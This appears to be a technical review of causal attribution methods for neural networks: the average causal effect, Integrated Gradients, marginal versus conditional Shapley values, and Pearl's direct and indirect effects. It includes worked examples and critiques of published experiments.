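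For x1·x2², the results lie on the straight line y = a. The ACE at a = 2 is 2 when the settings run from −3 to 3 (baseline 0) and 0.5 when they run from 0 to 3 (baseline 1.5). One sentence in the paper reverses the subtraction, which would flip every sign, so anyone implementing the method should follow the definition.

The Bayesian fit also gives a variance at each point, which measures uncertainty about the polynomial. Chattopadhyay and colleagues interpret it as the model's confidence in its decision, but the network's prediction could be very uncertain even where the polynomial fits perfectly. A large variance is a reason to run the calculation at more settings. Polynomials fit sudden jumps poorly, for example when a network approves loans only above a certain income. The paper mentions splines, which join several short polynomials, as an alternative.

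### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward in its hidden units. It can be unfolded into a feedforward network with a separate copy for each time step. If the recurrent network's outputs do not return as inputs, the average causal effect is calculated in the same way as for a feedforward network.

In many forecasting tasks, however, the network's output at one step becomes its input at the next. Changing an early input then changes later ones, which violates the assumption that inputs do not cause one another. In this case the network itself contains the missing equations, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues can simulate the consequences:

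1. Take a training sequence and keep its inputs up to the time of the intervention.
2. Set the chosen input at that time to a.
3. Let the network generate the later inputs from its own outputs.
4. Do this for every training sequence, then calculate the means and covariances of the simulated inputs.
5. Use these in the Taylor formula, and repeat for other values of a.

This loses most of the formula's speed advantage, because every setting again requires a pass through all the training sequences. The analyst could instead run each simulated sequence to its final output and average the outputs, which would avoid the error of the quadratic approximation.

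To reduce computation, Chattopadhyay and colleagues limit how far back they look. For each sequence, they use the derivatives of the output to find the longest delay at which an earlier input still affects it, then average this delay over the dataset. The average was about 20 seconds for a network that predicts the course of aircraft. Derivatives in a smooth network are rarely exactly zero, so in practice the limit depends on how small a derivative must be for the analyst to ignore it.

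## The average causal effect tested

Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments with the ACE. In two of them, on artificial sequences and on a network that draws digits, they knew part of the right answer in advance because of how they had built the data or the inputs. The other two, on iris flowers and aircraft, illustrate the results but can't confirm that they are correct.

### Sequences with three informative values

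In the artificial data, each sequence contains 10 to 15 numbers. For half of the sequences, the first three numbers vary around 1 and the label is 1. For the other half, they vary around −1 and the label is 0. The remaining numbers vary around 0 and are unrelated to the label. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a recurrent network with a single hidden unit on these sequences, and it reached 98.94% accuracy.

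They scored the values with the ACE and with Integrated Gradients. As a check, they took a million test sequences, replaced one value at a time with a random number around 0, and counted how many predicted labels changed.

| Value | ACE | Integrated Gradients | Labels changed per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1,956 |
| Second | 0.72 | 0.28 | 9 |
| Third | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the third value doesn't affect the network's output, that the ACE correctly gives it zero, and that correlations between the inputs distorted its Integrated Gradients score. The last point can't be right as stated. Integrated Gradients uses only the network, the input and the baseline, so correlations in the data can affect its scores only through what the network has learned. It also gives zero to any input that doesn't affect the output. If the third value's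 score of 0.20 is accurate, the output does depend on that value somewhere between the baseline and the sequence.

The replacement check is compatible with that, because it counts only changed labels and so misses a change in the output from 0.99 to 0.97. It also replaces only one value at a time. A network that uses the third value only when the first two are unclear might never change its label in this check, because the first two are rarely both unclear.

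The check also gives little support to the other ACE scores. The ACE ranks the second value above the first, but replacing the first changed about 200 times as many labels. Integrated Gradients ranks them correctly. Both sets of scores show only positive contributions, so the ACE's zero could stand for a negative number. The published figures are also inconsistent. Replacing the second value raises the error rate from 1.059% to 1.072%, which would take at least 130 changed labels per million, not 9.

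Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, used the same kind of data with a three-layer network and twelve inputs. The third value had about as large an effect as the first two. One of their six estimation methods gave effects of 1.69, 1.58 and 1.83. This is compatible with the earlier result because, when three inputs carry the same information, one network may rely on two of them and another on all three.

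The estimates come from 1,000 recorded inputs and outputs, analysed with methods meant for situations where nobody can intervene. These methods can be very unstable. In a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, the six estimates for one measure of vocal unsteadiness ranged from −4,804 to 23,826. Anyone who can run the network can avoid this problem by setting the input and averaging the outputs.

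### A network that draws digits

For the digit experiment, Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a few numbers and redraw them from those numbers. They kept only the part that redraws images, which takes ten switches, one per digit, and ten continuous numbers that control variations in style, and outputs the pixels.

Turning on a digit's switch had a positive ACE on the pixels where that digit's strokes lie. Of the ten continuous inputs, one rotated the digit, another changed its size, and the other eight had no visible effect at values between −3 and 3.

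This is a real test for the switches, because training had tied each one to a digit beforehand. The continuous inputs had no assigned meaning, so the researchers confirmed that they controlled rotation and size by varying them and looking at the resulting drawings, which is almost the same calculation as the ACE. They averaged the outputs directly, so the experiment doesn't test the accuracy of their Taylor formula.

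The switches do not quite fit the method's main assumption either. Exactly one must be on at a time, so turning on the switch for 3 means turning off the others. Chattopadhyay and colleagues handled this by changing the switches together.

### Flowers and aircraft

In the network trained on the iris data, small petals had a positive ACE for setosa, medium ones for versicolor and large ones for virginica. These effects are more informative than a mean sensitivity, which had suggested that shorter petals favour versicolor.

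Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared the curves with a decision tree trained on the same flowers. Wherever the tree used petal width to predict a species, petal width also had a strongly positive ACE for that species. But the tree did not learn from the network, so the agreement suggests that both models found a similar rule. It does not independently confirm the ACE. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also say that no other attribution method offers such a global view, although partial dependence plots have offered one since 2001.

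They trained a recurrent network on NASA flight data to predict a plane's course, then examined one abnormal landing. According to the flight data report, a slippery runway had kept the pilot from braking in time, and the plane accelerated sharply after touchdown. They looked at the network's output for sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown. Sideways and forward acceleration, pitch and roll over the preceding seven seconds had a large ACE on this output. A normal flight showed no such pattern, and Integrated Gradients did not clearly distinguish the two flights.

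The ACE describes how the network computes its forecast, which need not match the report's account of what happened to the plane. A network could forecast the acceleration well from signals unrelated to the runway. The experiment used one abnormal flight and one normal one, so it is best read as an illustration.

### The dispute over a·b

Chattopadhyay and colleagues base their main argument against Integrated Gradients on the product a·b, where the method's score for a is about 3.5 at (3, 5) but about 51 at (3, 100). Each score is the average of b along the line from the baseline (2, 2) to the input, which is (2 + 5)/2 in the first case and (2 + 100)/2 in the second.

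They call the difference misleading and attribute the entire change in the output to b. This attribution does not hold for either point on its own. Moving only b from 2 to 5 raises the output from 4 to 10, but the output at (3, 5) is 15, so a must also have contributed.

Their statement is true of a different comparison, from (3, 5) to (3, 100), where only b changes. If (3, 5) is the baseline, Integrated Gradients scores a at 0 and b at 285, which is the whole difference. The example therefore shows that the baseline has to match the question, not that there is a bias.

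### Effects that cancel in the average

The same kind of product shows the weakness of the ACE. In the test function f = x1·x2 + x3, both x1 and x2 have an ACE of zero at every setting. Yet setting x1 to a changes the output substantially, to a·X2 + X3, which has mean 0 and variance a² + 1.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score above 2. With x1 set to 0 for everyone, the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the lender approves 2.3% of applicants. With x1 set to 3, the standard deviation is about 3.2 and the lender approves 26%. The average score is 0 in both cases, so the ACE shows no difference.

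One remedy is to look at the individual effects before averaging them. Moving x1 from 0 to 1 changes each person's output by their own x2. These changes average to zero, but their standard deviation is 1 and their average absolute value is 0.80. Reporting either figure next to the ACE would keep readers from taking the zero to mean "no effect".

Another remedy is to compare the whole distribution of outputs at different settings, as in the lending example. This works for questions about a population, such as how many people a lender approves, but it can miss changes for individuals. Setting x1 to 1 or to −1 gives the same distribution of scores, because X2 is symmetric around zero, but a person with x2 = 0.5 and x3 = 0 scores 0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. Checking individual effects is safer, because the distribution can change only if some individual effect is nonzero.

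### The Taylor formula on relu networks

On a relu network, the correction in the Taylor formula is usually zero, so the formula gives only the output at the mean of the other inputs. This matters for the 2019 experiments because Chattopadhyay and colleagues' iris network uses relu units.

For relu(x1 + x2), with X2 standard normal and x1 set to −0.5, the formula gives an average of 0, but the true average is 0.198. The formula evaluates the output and its second derivative at the mean of X2, where the unit receives −0.5 and both are 0. However, X2 exceeds 0.5 in 31% of cases, and the output is positive in all of them.

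| x1 set to | Taylor formula | True average |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.008 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.198 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.698 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.008 |

Subtracting a baseline does not remove the error, because the true average rises by 0.189 between the settings −2 and −0.5 while the formula gives no change. The error is largest near the corner, and real networks have many corners.

Researchers who use second derivatives to find interactions between inputs are familiar with this problem. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) replaces each relu in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth curve (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βx)) that approaches relu as β increases. This gives usable second derivatives, but it does not make the Taylor formula reliable. With x1 set to −0.5, the formula gives 0.59 for β = 1, 0.19 for β = 5 and 0.03 for β = 10. The value for β = 5 is close to the true average only by luck, since at x1 =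 0 the same β gives 0.76 when the true average is 0.40.

*SmoothHess* (2023) smooths the whole network by averaging it over Gaussian noise, then takes the second derivatives of the result. If the noise had the same distribution as the other inputs, the smoothed output would be the interventional expectation, and the derivatives would be unnecessary. Some methods for finding interactions still replace relu with a smooth function, such as *H-Sets* (2026) for image classifiers.

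Direct averaging works even when the function has corners. In the example, the estimated average has a standard error of about 0.04 with 100 draws of X2 and 0.004 with 10,000.

### Later variants

*Neural Networks Decoded* redefines the average causal effect so that it can also describe the inside of a network. The method first puts neighbouring layers into one group if their activity is nearly the same. In a network trained on handwritten digits, eight layer outputs formed four groups. It then proceeds as follows:

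1. Replace some of the inputs with a baseline value.
2. Convert each group's activity into a probability distribution, before and after the replacement.
3. Measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.
4. Average the result over the data.

Because a divergence is never negative, opposite effects no longer cancel, but the score also no longer shows the direction of an effect. The accompanying text describes the divergence as signed, but the formula takes an absolute value. If the sign were restored, the effects could cancel again. Converting activations into probabilities also hides some changes, because adding the same amount to every activation in a group leaves the distribution unchanged.

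The method's developers tested it against several others by randomly altering the pixels each had marked as important and counting how often the prediction changed. Their method did best on the digits, which is evidence that it finds influential pixels, but the test does not check the size of the effects. They also used the layer groups to build a network that was 99.4% smaller, and accuracy fell only from 99.64% to 99.48%. This mainly shows that the original network was much larger than it needed to be for reading digits.

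Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive ACE*, use the ACE during training to try to make a network work better on unfamiliar kinds of image. For each image, they calculate the ACE of each internal feature on the predicted class and collect the results in a vector. The training objective favours similar vectors for images of the same class and dissimilar vectors for images of different classes.

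The gains over ordinary training were small. Average accuracy rose from 98.1% to 98.5% on rotated digits, from 77.8% to 78.1% on photographs from four collections, and from 87.2% to 87.3% on a mixture of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. With only two runs per dataset, the last two differences could easily be due to chance.

We would learn little about the ACE even from a larger gain, because Wang and colleagues apply it to a linear part of the network. Before any conversion into probabilities, a feature's ACE there is its weight times the distance of its value from the middle of its range. Comparing two ACE vectors therefore amounts to comparing the features themselves, with more emphasis on those the classifier uses heavily.

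Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, intervene on weights instead of inputs. They remove or weaken the connections that lead out of a unit, measure the average change in the score for a class, and use a t-test to check whether that average differs from zero. They start at the last layer and work backwards, keeping the units whose removal significantly lowers the score. When they repeated the procedure 1,000 times, weakening the connections by different amounts, 98% to 100% of the units they found appeared in every run. This stability is reassuring, but the t-test is applied to an average, so a unit that raises the score for half of the images and lowers it by the same amount for the rest would be judged irrelevant.

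### Tests on transformers

The 2019 experiments did not include transformers, the networks behind current language models. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a measure closely related to the ACE on a transformer, shifting each numerical input by one standard deviation and averaging the change in the predictions. The results correlated strongly with gradient attributions, especially on data with linear relationships, as expected, since the effect of a shift on a linear function is the slope times the size of the shift.

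The average causal effect is harder to apply to text, which a language model reads as tokens (words or pieces of words). Tokens have no lowest or highest value, so there is no range over which to average the settings, and the mean of several tokens is not a token. Recent work therefore usually compares the model's outputs on a text with and without a certain piece. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines the influence of tokens as the effect of removing them. Measuring this directly takes a lot of computation, so the method learns to predict it from the model's attention weights, which control how much information the model takes from each earlier token.

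*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The method divides the text into units such as reasoning steps, intervenes on some of them, and records how the probabilities of later units change. A linear regression then estimates the effect of each unit on each later one.

If every unit is present or absent with equal probability, independently of the others, such a regression estimates an average causal effect for inputs with two values. Suppose a conclusion's score is 1 if both of two premises are present and 0 otherwise. Each premise then has an average effect of 0.5. If either premise alone is enough for a score of 1, each also has an average effect of 0.5. Average effects therefore don't distinguish a necessary premise from a redundant one, which is the same difficulty as with the third value in the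 artificial sequences.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied how averaging affects attributions inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They split the activity of one layer into 32,768 features and trained small classifiers to recognise positive film reviews from those features. They scored the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient. Then they changed the features one at a time and measured how much each change shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

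In the nonlinear classifier, the three methods' rankings correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but at no more than 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right. For 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared SHAP scores for the individual sentence with scores averaged over many sentences. Among the features active in a sentence, the individual scores correlated weakly and positively with the direction of the effects (0.14 and 0.09 for the two classifiers), while the averaged scores correlated negatively (−0.31 and −0.44). The averaged scores still predicted the size of the effects at least as well as the individual scores did.

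This fits the argument that averaging can destroy information about direction. The test is imperfect, though, because the scores explain the added classifiers while the interventions act on the language model, which may account for part of the mismatch.

The choice of intervention also matters. *FlyHack* (2026) compares attributions with the effects of changing each connection in a model of the fly's visual system. The attributions ranked the important connections highly whichever replacement value the experiment used, but the sizes of the scores were meaningful only for the replacement value they were built for. Similarly, an ACE measured from the average setting does not give the effect of switching an input off.

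None of these studies of transformers calculates the ACE as defined in 2019. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025) cite the ACE in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* but leave it out of their comparison of attribution methods. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) compare attributions with exactly known effects of interventions in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, but they use inputs that cause one another, and the ACE assumes that inputs do not.

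## Setting an input versus observing it

An analyst computes an average causal effect by setting one input and drawing the others from their ordinary distribution. Researchers disagree about whether to draw the other inputs this way or to give them values that usually occur with the set value. Most of the dispute concerns the Shapley value, the basis of the popular attribution software SHAP.

### The Shapley value

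In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint profit among players who earn more together than apart. In a network, the players are the inputs. Let v(S) be the average output when only the inputs in the set S have their actual values. Adding input i to S changes this average, but the size of the change depends on which inputs are already in S. The Shapley value therefore averages the change over every order in which the n inputs could join:

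φi = Σ_S [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of inputs that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The factorial factor is the fraction of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The scores of all the inputs add up to the network's output minus its ordinary average.

Changing inputs one at a time can miss their joint effect. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) gives the example of a classifier that accepts only people who are old and have a high income. A young person with a low income is still rejected if only one of those inputs changes. In the paper's test of an income classifier on census data, more than half of 19,537 people had no single input that could change their result.

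The Shapley value detects such joint effects because it also adds each input after others. In the test function f = x1·x2 + x3, the ACE of x1 is zero at every setting. At u = (2, 0.5, 1, 1), adding x1 before x2 leaves the average unchanged, but adding it after x2 raises the average by 1. x1 comes after x2 in half of the orders, so the Shapley value of x1 is 0.5.

For a given v, only the Shapley value satisfies the three axioms that Datta and colleagues use: the scores add up to the total, two inputs that always contribute equally get equal scores, and an input that contributes more to every set gets a higher score. These axioms do not determine v. A network needs a number for every input, so someone has to decide what its output is when some inputs are missing.

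### Conditional and marginal averages

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and defined v(S) as a conditional expectation:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

This average is hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee approximate it by assuming that the inputs are independent. The missing inputs can then come from their ordinary joint distribution, which gives the marginal version:

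v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Datta and colleagues had already chosen the marginal version a year earlier, as the definition they wanted and not as an approximation.

In the test function, x1 and x2 are independent of everything else, so both versions give them 0.5 each. The versions differ for job grade (x3) and schooling (x4), which have a correlation of 0.8:

| Known inputs | Marginal v | Conditional v |
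|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 1 | 1 |
| x4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| x3 and x4 | 1 | 1 |

Learning that x4 = 1 raises the expected job grade (x3) to 0.8, and the expected output rises with it. In the conditional version, x4 therefore gets 0.8 when it joins before x3 and 0 when it joins after, which averages to 0.4. x3 gets 1 when it joins first and 0.2 when it joins second.

| Version | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Sum |
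|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 |

The network does not use schooling, yet schooling gets a score of 0.4. For a person with the same schooling but an average job grade (x3 = 0), the conditional scores are 0.4 for schooling and −0.4 for job grade, although neither input moves the output away from its average. Job grade gets −0.4 because it is lower than expected for someone with that much schooling.

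This is consistent with the "dummy" axiom, which requires a score of zero for any input that never changes v, because x4 does change v in the conditional version.

### The causal argument for the marginal version

Janzing and colleagues argue that Lundberg and Lee's approximation is the right definition and that the conditional expectation is the wrong one. Their argument has five steps:

1. The task is to explain why an algorithm's output for one case differs from its average output. The algorithm's inputs are the causes of that output, whatever causes what in the world. A disease causes its symptoms, but the symptoms on a form cause a diagnostic program's answer.
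2. A feature's true value and the number that enters the algorithm are separate variables, so someone could change the number without changing the person.
3. Keeping some inputs and dropping the rest means setting the kept numbers by intervention and leaving the others alone.
4. Setting a number cuts its link to the true value, and therefore to the other inputs. Those inputs keep their ordinary joint distribution, including the correlations among themselves.
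5. The average output is then E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], which is the marginal version.

The second step removes the need for Chattopadhyay and colleagues' assumption that no input causes another, because typing a higher number for schooling does not change the job grade entered on the form.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with f = x1, where X1 and X2 are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. If both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. The marginal version attributes all of this to x1, while the conditional version gives 0.25 to each input. A network that copied x2 instead would have the same conditional scores, because the two networks agree on every case that occurs, but the marginal version would attribute the full 0.5 to x2.

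An auditor may need to know whether a program uses an input or whether the input is only correlated with its decisions. Datta and colleagues imagine a moving company whose hiring program knows each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. The program approves 20% of women. Randomizing the women's gender entries changes nothing, but randomizing their lifting ability raises the number of women hired by 20%. The program therefore relies on lifting ability, which the company could defend in court as a business necessity.

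Datta and colleagues also trained real classifiers with and without gender as an input. For a logistic regression on the census data, removing gender lowered the correlation between gender and the predicted income class only from 0.218 to 0.215, while the measured influence of gender fell from 0.036 to exactly 0.

The third step of the argument is the easiest to dispute, because dropping an input can also mean not knowing its value. Someone who knows only that an applicant has x4 = 1 should expect a score of 0.8, not 0. Janzing and colleagues show which average describes the effect of setting an input, but they don't show that every user of an explanation wants to know that effect.

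Their experiments do not settle this either. They used linear functions and took an input's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. In simulations with three and ten normally distributed inputs, marginal scores were closer to this standard than conditional ones, and were most precise for inputs with a coefficient of zero. They then did 1,000 runs on 10,299 records of smartphone motion data. In each run, they picked four of the 561 measurements at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explained its output for a random record. The marginal scores were again closer to the standard.

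However, for a linear function, the coefficient times the distance from the mean is the marginal Shapley value, as Lundberg and Lee had noted. The experiments therefore used marginal values as the standard for conditional scores. By that standard, the conditional score of 0.6 for job grade is too low by 0.4, even though it is correct under the conditional definition. The smartphone results do show that the two versions can differ on real data, although some of the gap may come from errors in estimating the conditional distribution.

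### Combinations that never occur

Marginal averaging shares a weakness with partial dependence because both run the network on combinations of values that may never occur. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out that shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also includes gender produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

Suppose a network predicts a hospital stay of 5 days for pregnant women and 0 days for everyone else, and one patient in ten is pregnant. The training data say nothing about pregnant men, so the network's output for them is arbitrary. The scores for a man who is not pregnant are:

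| Output for a pregnant man | Marginal: male | Marginal: not pregnant | Conditional: male | Conditional: not pregnant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 5 days | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 100 days | 4.75 | −5.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The three networks make the same prediction for every patient who can exist. In the third, being male appears to add 4.75 days, according to the marginal score. This correctly describes the function, because entering "male" for every patient would raise the average output from 0.5 to 10 days. But the score depends entirely on outputs the hospital will never use.

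Hooker and Mentch found that trained models can be unreliable in such regions. They simulated 2,000 cases in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise, trained small neural networks and random forests on them, and measured each input's importance by shuffling it. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, this measure ranked them above three others with the same weight, and often above one with a weight 20% larger, for both kinds of model. In a simpler simulation, the predictions of 100 neural networks varied much more from one network to another far from the data than close to it.

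Shuffling distorts the ranking because of how flexible models extrapolate, so the size of the distortion depends on the model. There is no distortion when shuffling is applied to the true formula or to a fitted linear model. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ten-input simulation. The correlation between two of the inputs raised their importance in the random forests but hardly changed it in the neural networks.

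They also found, on data about Boston house prices, that extrapolation had little effect on a neural network and a random forest. It had the worst effect on a linear regression that included products of inputs. For a house that this model valued at 6.0, the SHAP score of the tax rate was 448, because the calculation included absurd predictions, one of them around −1,000.

Borgonovo and colleagues recommend shuffling in a way that preserves the correlations, but this changes what the index measures. In the ten-input simulation, the correct importance of each correlated input falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, even though the weights stay the same, because each input carries little information that the other lacks.

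Sarpong and Commey describe a compromise that keeps the marginal calculation but restricts it to combinations close to the data. Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) set a similar limit in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, where they assume that only interventions with a positive probability in the observed data are possible.

Restricting the average to plausible values can bring back the behaviour that Janzing and colleagues objected to. In the test function, the job grades that are plausible for someone with x4 = 1 are above zero on average. If the calculation uses only those grades, schooling gets a positive score again.

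### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) recommend marginal scores for explaining a particular model and conditional scores for learning about the data, and they give an example of each.

In the first example, a logistic regression predicted whether borrowers on a lending site would default. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the inputs by their scores and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This had to happen, because in a logistic regression, replacing an input with its average lowers the log odds by that input's marginal score. The marginal score is still the relevant one for an applicant who wants to know which entries counted against them.

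In the second example, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep only a few of several correlated inputs. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking, because it also gives importance to genes that the lasso dropped while keeping a correlated one.

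The marginal scores did about as well as the conditional scores when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional scores took six hours. For questions about the data, choosing a suitable model may therefore be more practical than choosing a different average. A high rank in either list doesn't prove that a gene affects the response, since a gene that only correlates with one of the 40 also gets conditional credit.

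Conditional scores can also depend on variables that the model does not use. Using a survey of 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the variables being scored, it received a nonzero score and the other variables' relative scores fell, although the model had not changed. Similarly, in the test function, removing schooling from the variables being scored raises the conditional score of job grade from 0.6 to 1.

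Chen and colleagues suggest using this to detect bias. If a lender leaves out a sensitive attribute but the outputs still vary with it through correlated inputs, the attribute can get a non-zero conditional score. They acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can also reveal these inputs.

### Replies and results since 2024

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, rejects this division of labour and recommends the marginal version in general. Rozenfeld considers both orders in which two correlated inputs can join. When schooling joins first, it gets 0.8 and job grade gets 0.2, which would make sense if schooling determined job grade. When job grade joins first, it gets 1 and schooling gets 0, which would make sense if job grade determined schooling. The conditional score averages the two results, so Rozenfeld concludes that it treats a correlation as causation in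 both directions.

This is a strong objection to interpreting the 0.4 as an effect of schooling. It is much weaker against using the score to describe what can be inferred about the output from schooling, because that use makes no causal claim. Rozenfeld accepts that marginal averaging can create impossible cases, such as a child with a driving licence, but considers this a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation that analysts can often reduce.

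Common software now mostly follows Janzing's recommendation. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) notes that KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, two widely used algorithms, typically compute marginal values. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP do so by default. Someone who knows only Lundberg and Lee's definition could therefore mistake a marginal score of zero for evidence that an input carries no information about the output.

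In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice affects people's decisions. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Participants saw either one of eight versions of the Shapley value or no explanation. No version reliably improved accuracy. Compared with no explanation, conditional scores raised the odds of reporting greater confidence by 58%, while marginal scores raised them by 11%, an increase that could be due to chance.

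That study used logistic regressions and boosted decision trees, so the results may not carry over to neural networks. The participants also saw fast approximations of the scores, and those for the conditional version, which increased confidence the most, were among the least accurate. They agreed with a slower reference calculation on the most important input only 63% of the time, compared with 80% for the marginal version.

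## Effects in the network and effects in the world

The ACE and the marginal Shapley value describe how the network's output changes when somebody edits an entry on a loan form. To describe the effect of a change in the applicant, an analyst also needs the equations that relate the inputs to one another in the world.

The test function is f = x1·x2 + x3, where x3 is a person's job grade. Job grade depends on schooling, x4, through the equation X3 := 0.8·X4 + 0.6·noise. For the person at u = (2, 0.5, 1, 1), the noise is 1/3. If x4 were 2 instead of 1, their job grade would be 0.8·2 + 0.6·(1/3) = 1.8, and the score f would rise from 2 to 2.8.

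### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose an input moves from a reference value x* to a value x. Let Z stand for the inputs it influences, and Z(x) for the values they take after someone sets the input to x. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001, distinguishes three effects of the move:

- Total effect: f(x, Z(x)) − f(x*, Z(x*)). The input moves and the others respond.
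- Natural direct effect: f(x, Z(x*)) − f(x*, Z(x*)). The input moves, but the others keep the values they had at x*.
- Natural indirect effect: f(x*, Z(x)) − f(x*, Z(x*)). The input stays at x*, but the others change as if it had moved.

Analysts usually report these effects as population averages. When schooling moves from 0 to a, its direct effect on the score is 0, and its indirect and total effects are both 0.8·a. When job grade moves from 0 to a, its direct and total effects are both a. Its indirect effect is 0 because promoting people does not change their schooling.

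Direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. In an example Pearl discusses, a contraceptive pill may cause blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancies, which make clots more likely. A woman deciding whether to take the pill needs the total effect, while a biologist studying the drug may want the direct effect.

The relevant effect in discrimination cases is the direct one. Under an American court ruling quoted by Pearl, the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". A network can meet this standard and still disadvantage a group through other inputs. For example, the test function's output does not change when only schooling changes, but people with less schooling still get lower scores because of their job grades.

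Both kinds of effect can be measured on a trained model. Loftus and colleagues plot a total curve, where the other inputs respond to changes in the chosen input according to a causal model, alongside a direct curve, which is the ordinary partial dependence plot. In one example, a model predicts graduates' starting salaries from parental income and school funding. Parental income influences school funding, so its two curves can differ qualitatively as well as in size.

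For a controlled direct effect, the analyst chooses the values of the other inputs. Kancheti and colleagues explain the differences between the effects with a trial of a drug that lowers body mass index and also changes how much people exercise. If the organisers give everyone a gym membership, the trial measures a controlled direct effect at that level of exercise. If they give memberships only to people who already exercise, it measures the natural direct effect. If they don't intervene on exercise, it measures the total effect.

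For networks, Kancheti and colleagues average the controlled direct effect over the ordinary values of the other inputs. This average equals the difference between two points on the ACE curve, so the ACE is a direct effect when inputs cause one another.

### Why the parts may not add up

Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, adopt Pearl's definitions and describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects. This is true for linear functions but not in general. Take f = x·z, where z always equals x, and move x from 0 to 1:

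- Total effect: 1·1 − 0·0 = 1
- Direct effect: 1·0 − 0·0 = 0
- Indirect effect: 0·1 − 0·0 = 0

Pearl describes a patient who fits this pattern. The patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. If aspirin also does nothing on its own, neither would cure the patient alone, but the treatment does because the patient then takes both.

The missing 1 comes from the interaction of x and z. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse move. Moving x back from 1 to 0 while z stays at 1 changes the output by 0·1 − 1·1 = −1, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1. For a linear function, reversing the move only flips the sign of the direct effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

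An analyst can make the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect by measuring one of them after the other change has already happened. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* gives both versions. If x is already 1 when z changes, the indirect effect is 1·1 − 1·0 = 1 and the direct effect is 0. If z is already 1 when x changes, the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is 0. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Robins and Greenland called an effect "total" if it includes the interaction and "pure" if it does not. A statement such as "70% of the effect is direct" means little unless the analyst says which effect includes the interaction.

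### Causal Shapley values

The Shapley value can also take account of causes among the inputs. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the usual formula but define the average output for a set S of known inputs as

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Janzing and colleagues start from the same expression, but their intervention changes only the numbers that enter the algorithm. The intervention here changes the person, so the other inputs change in response.

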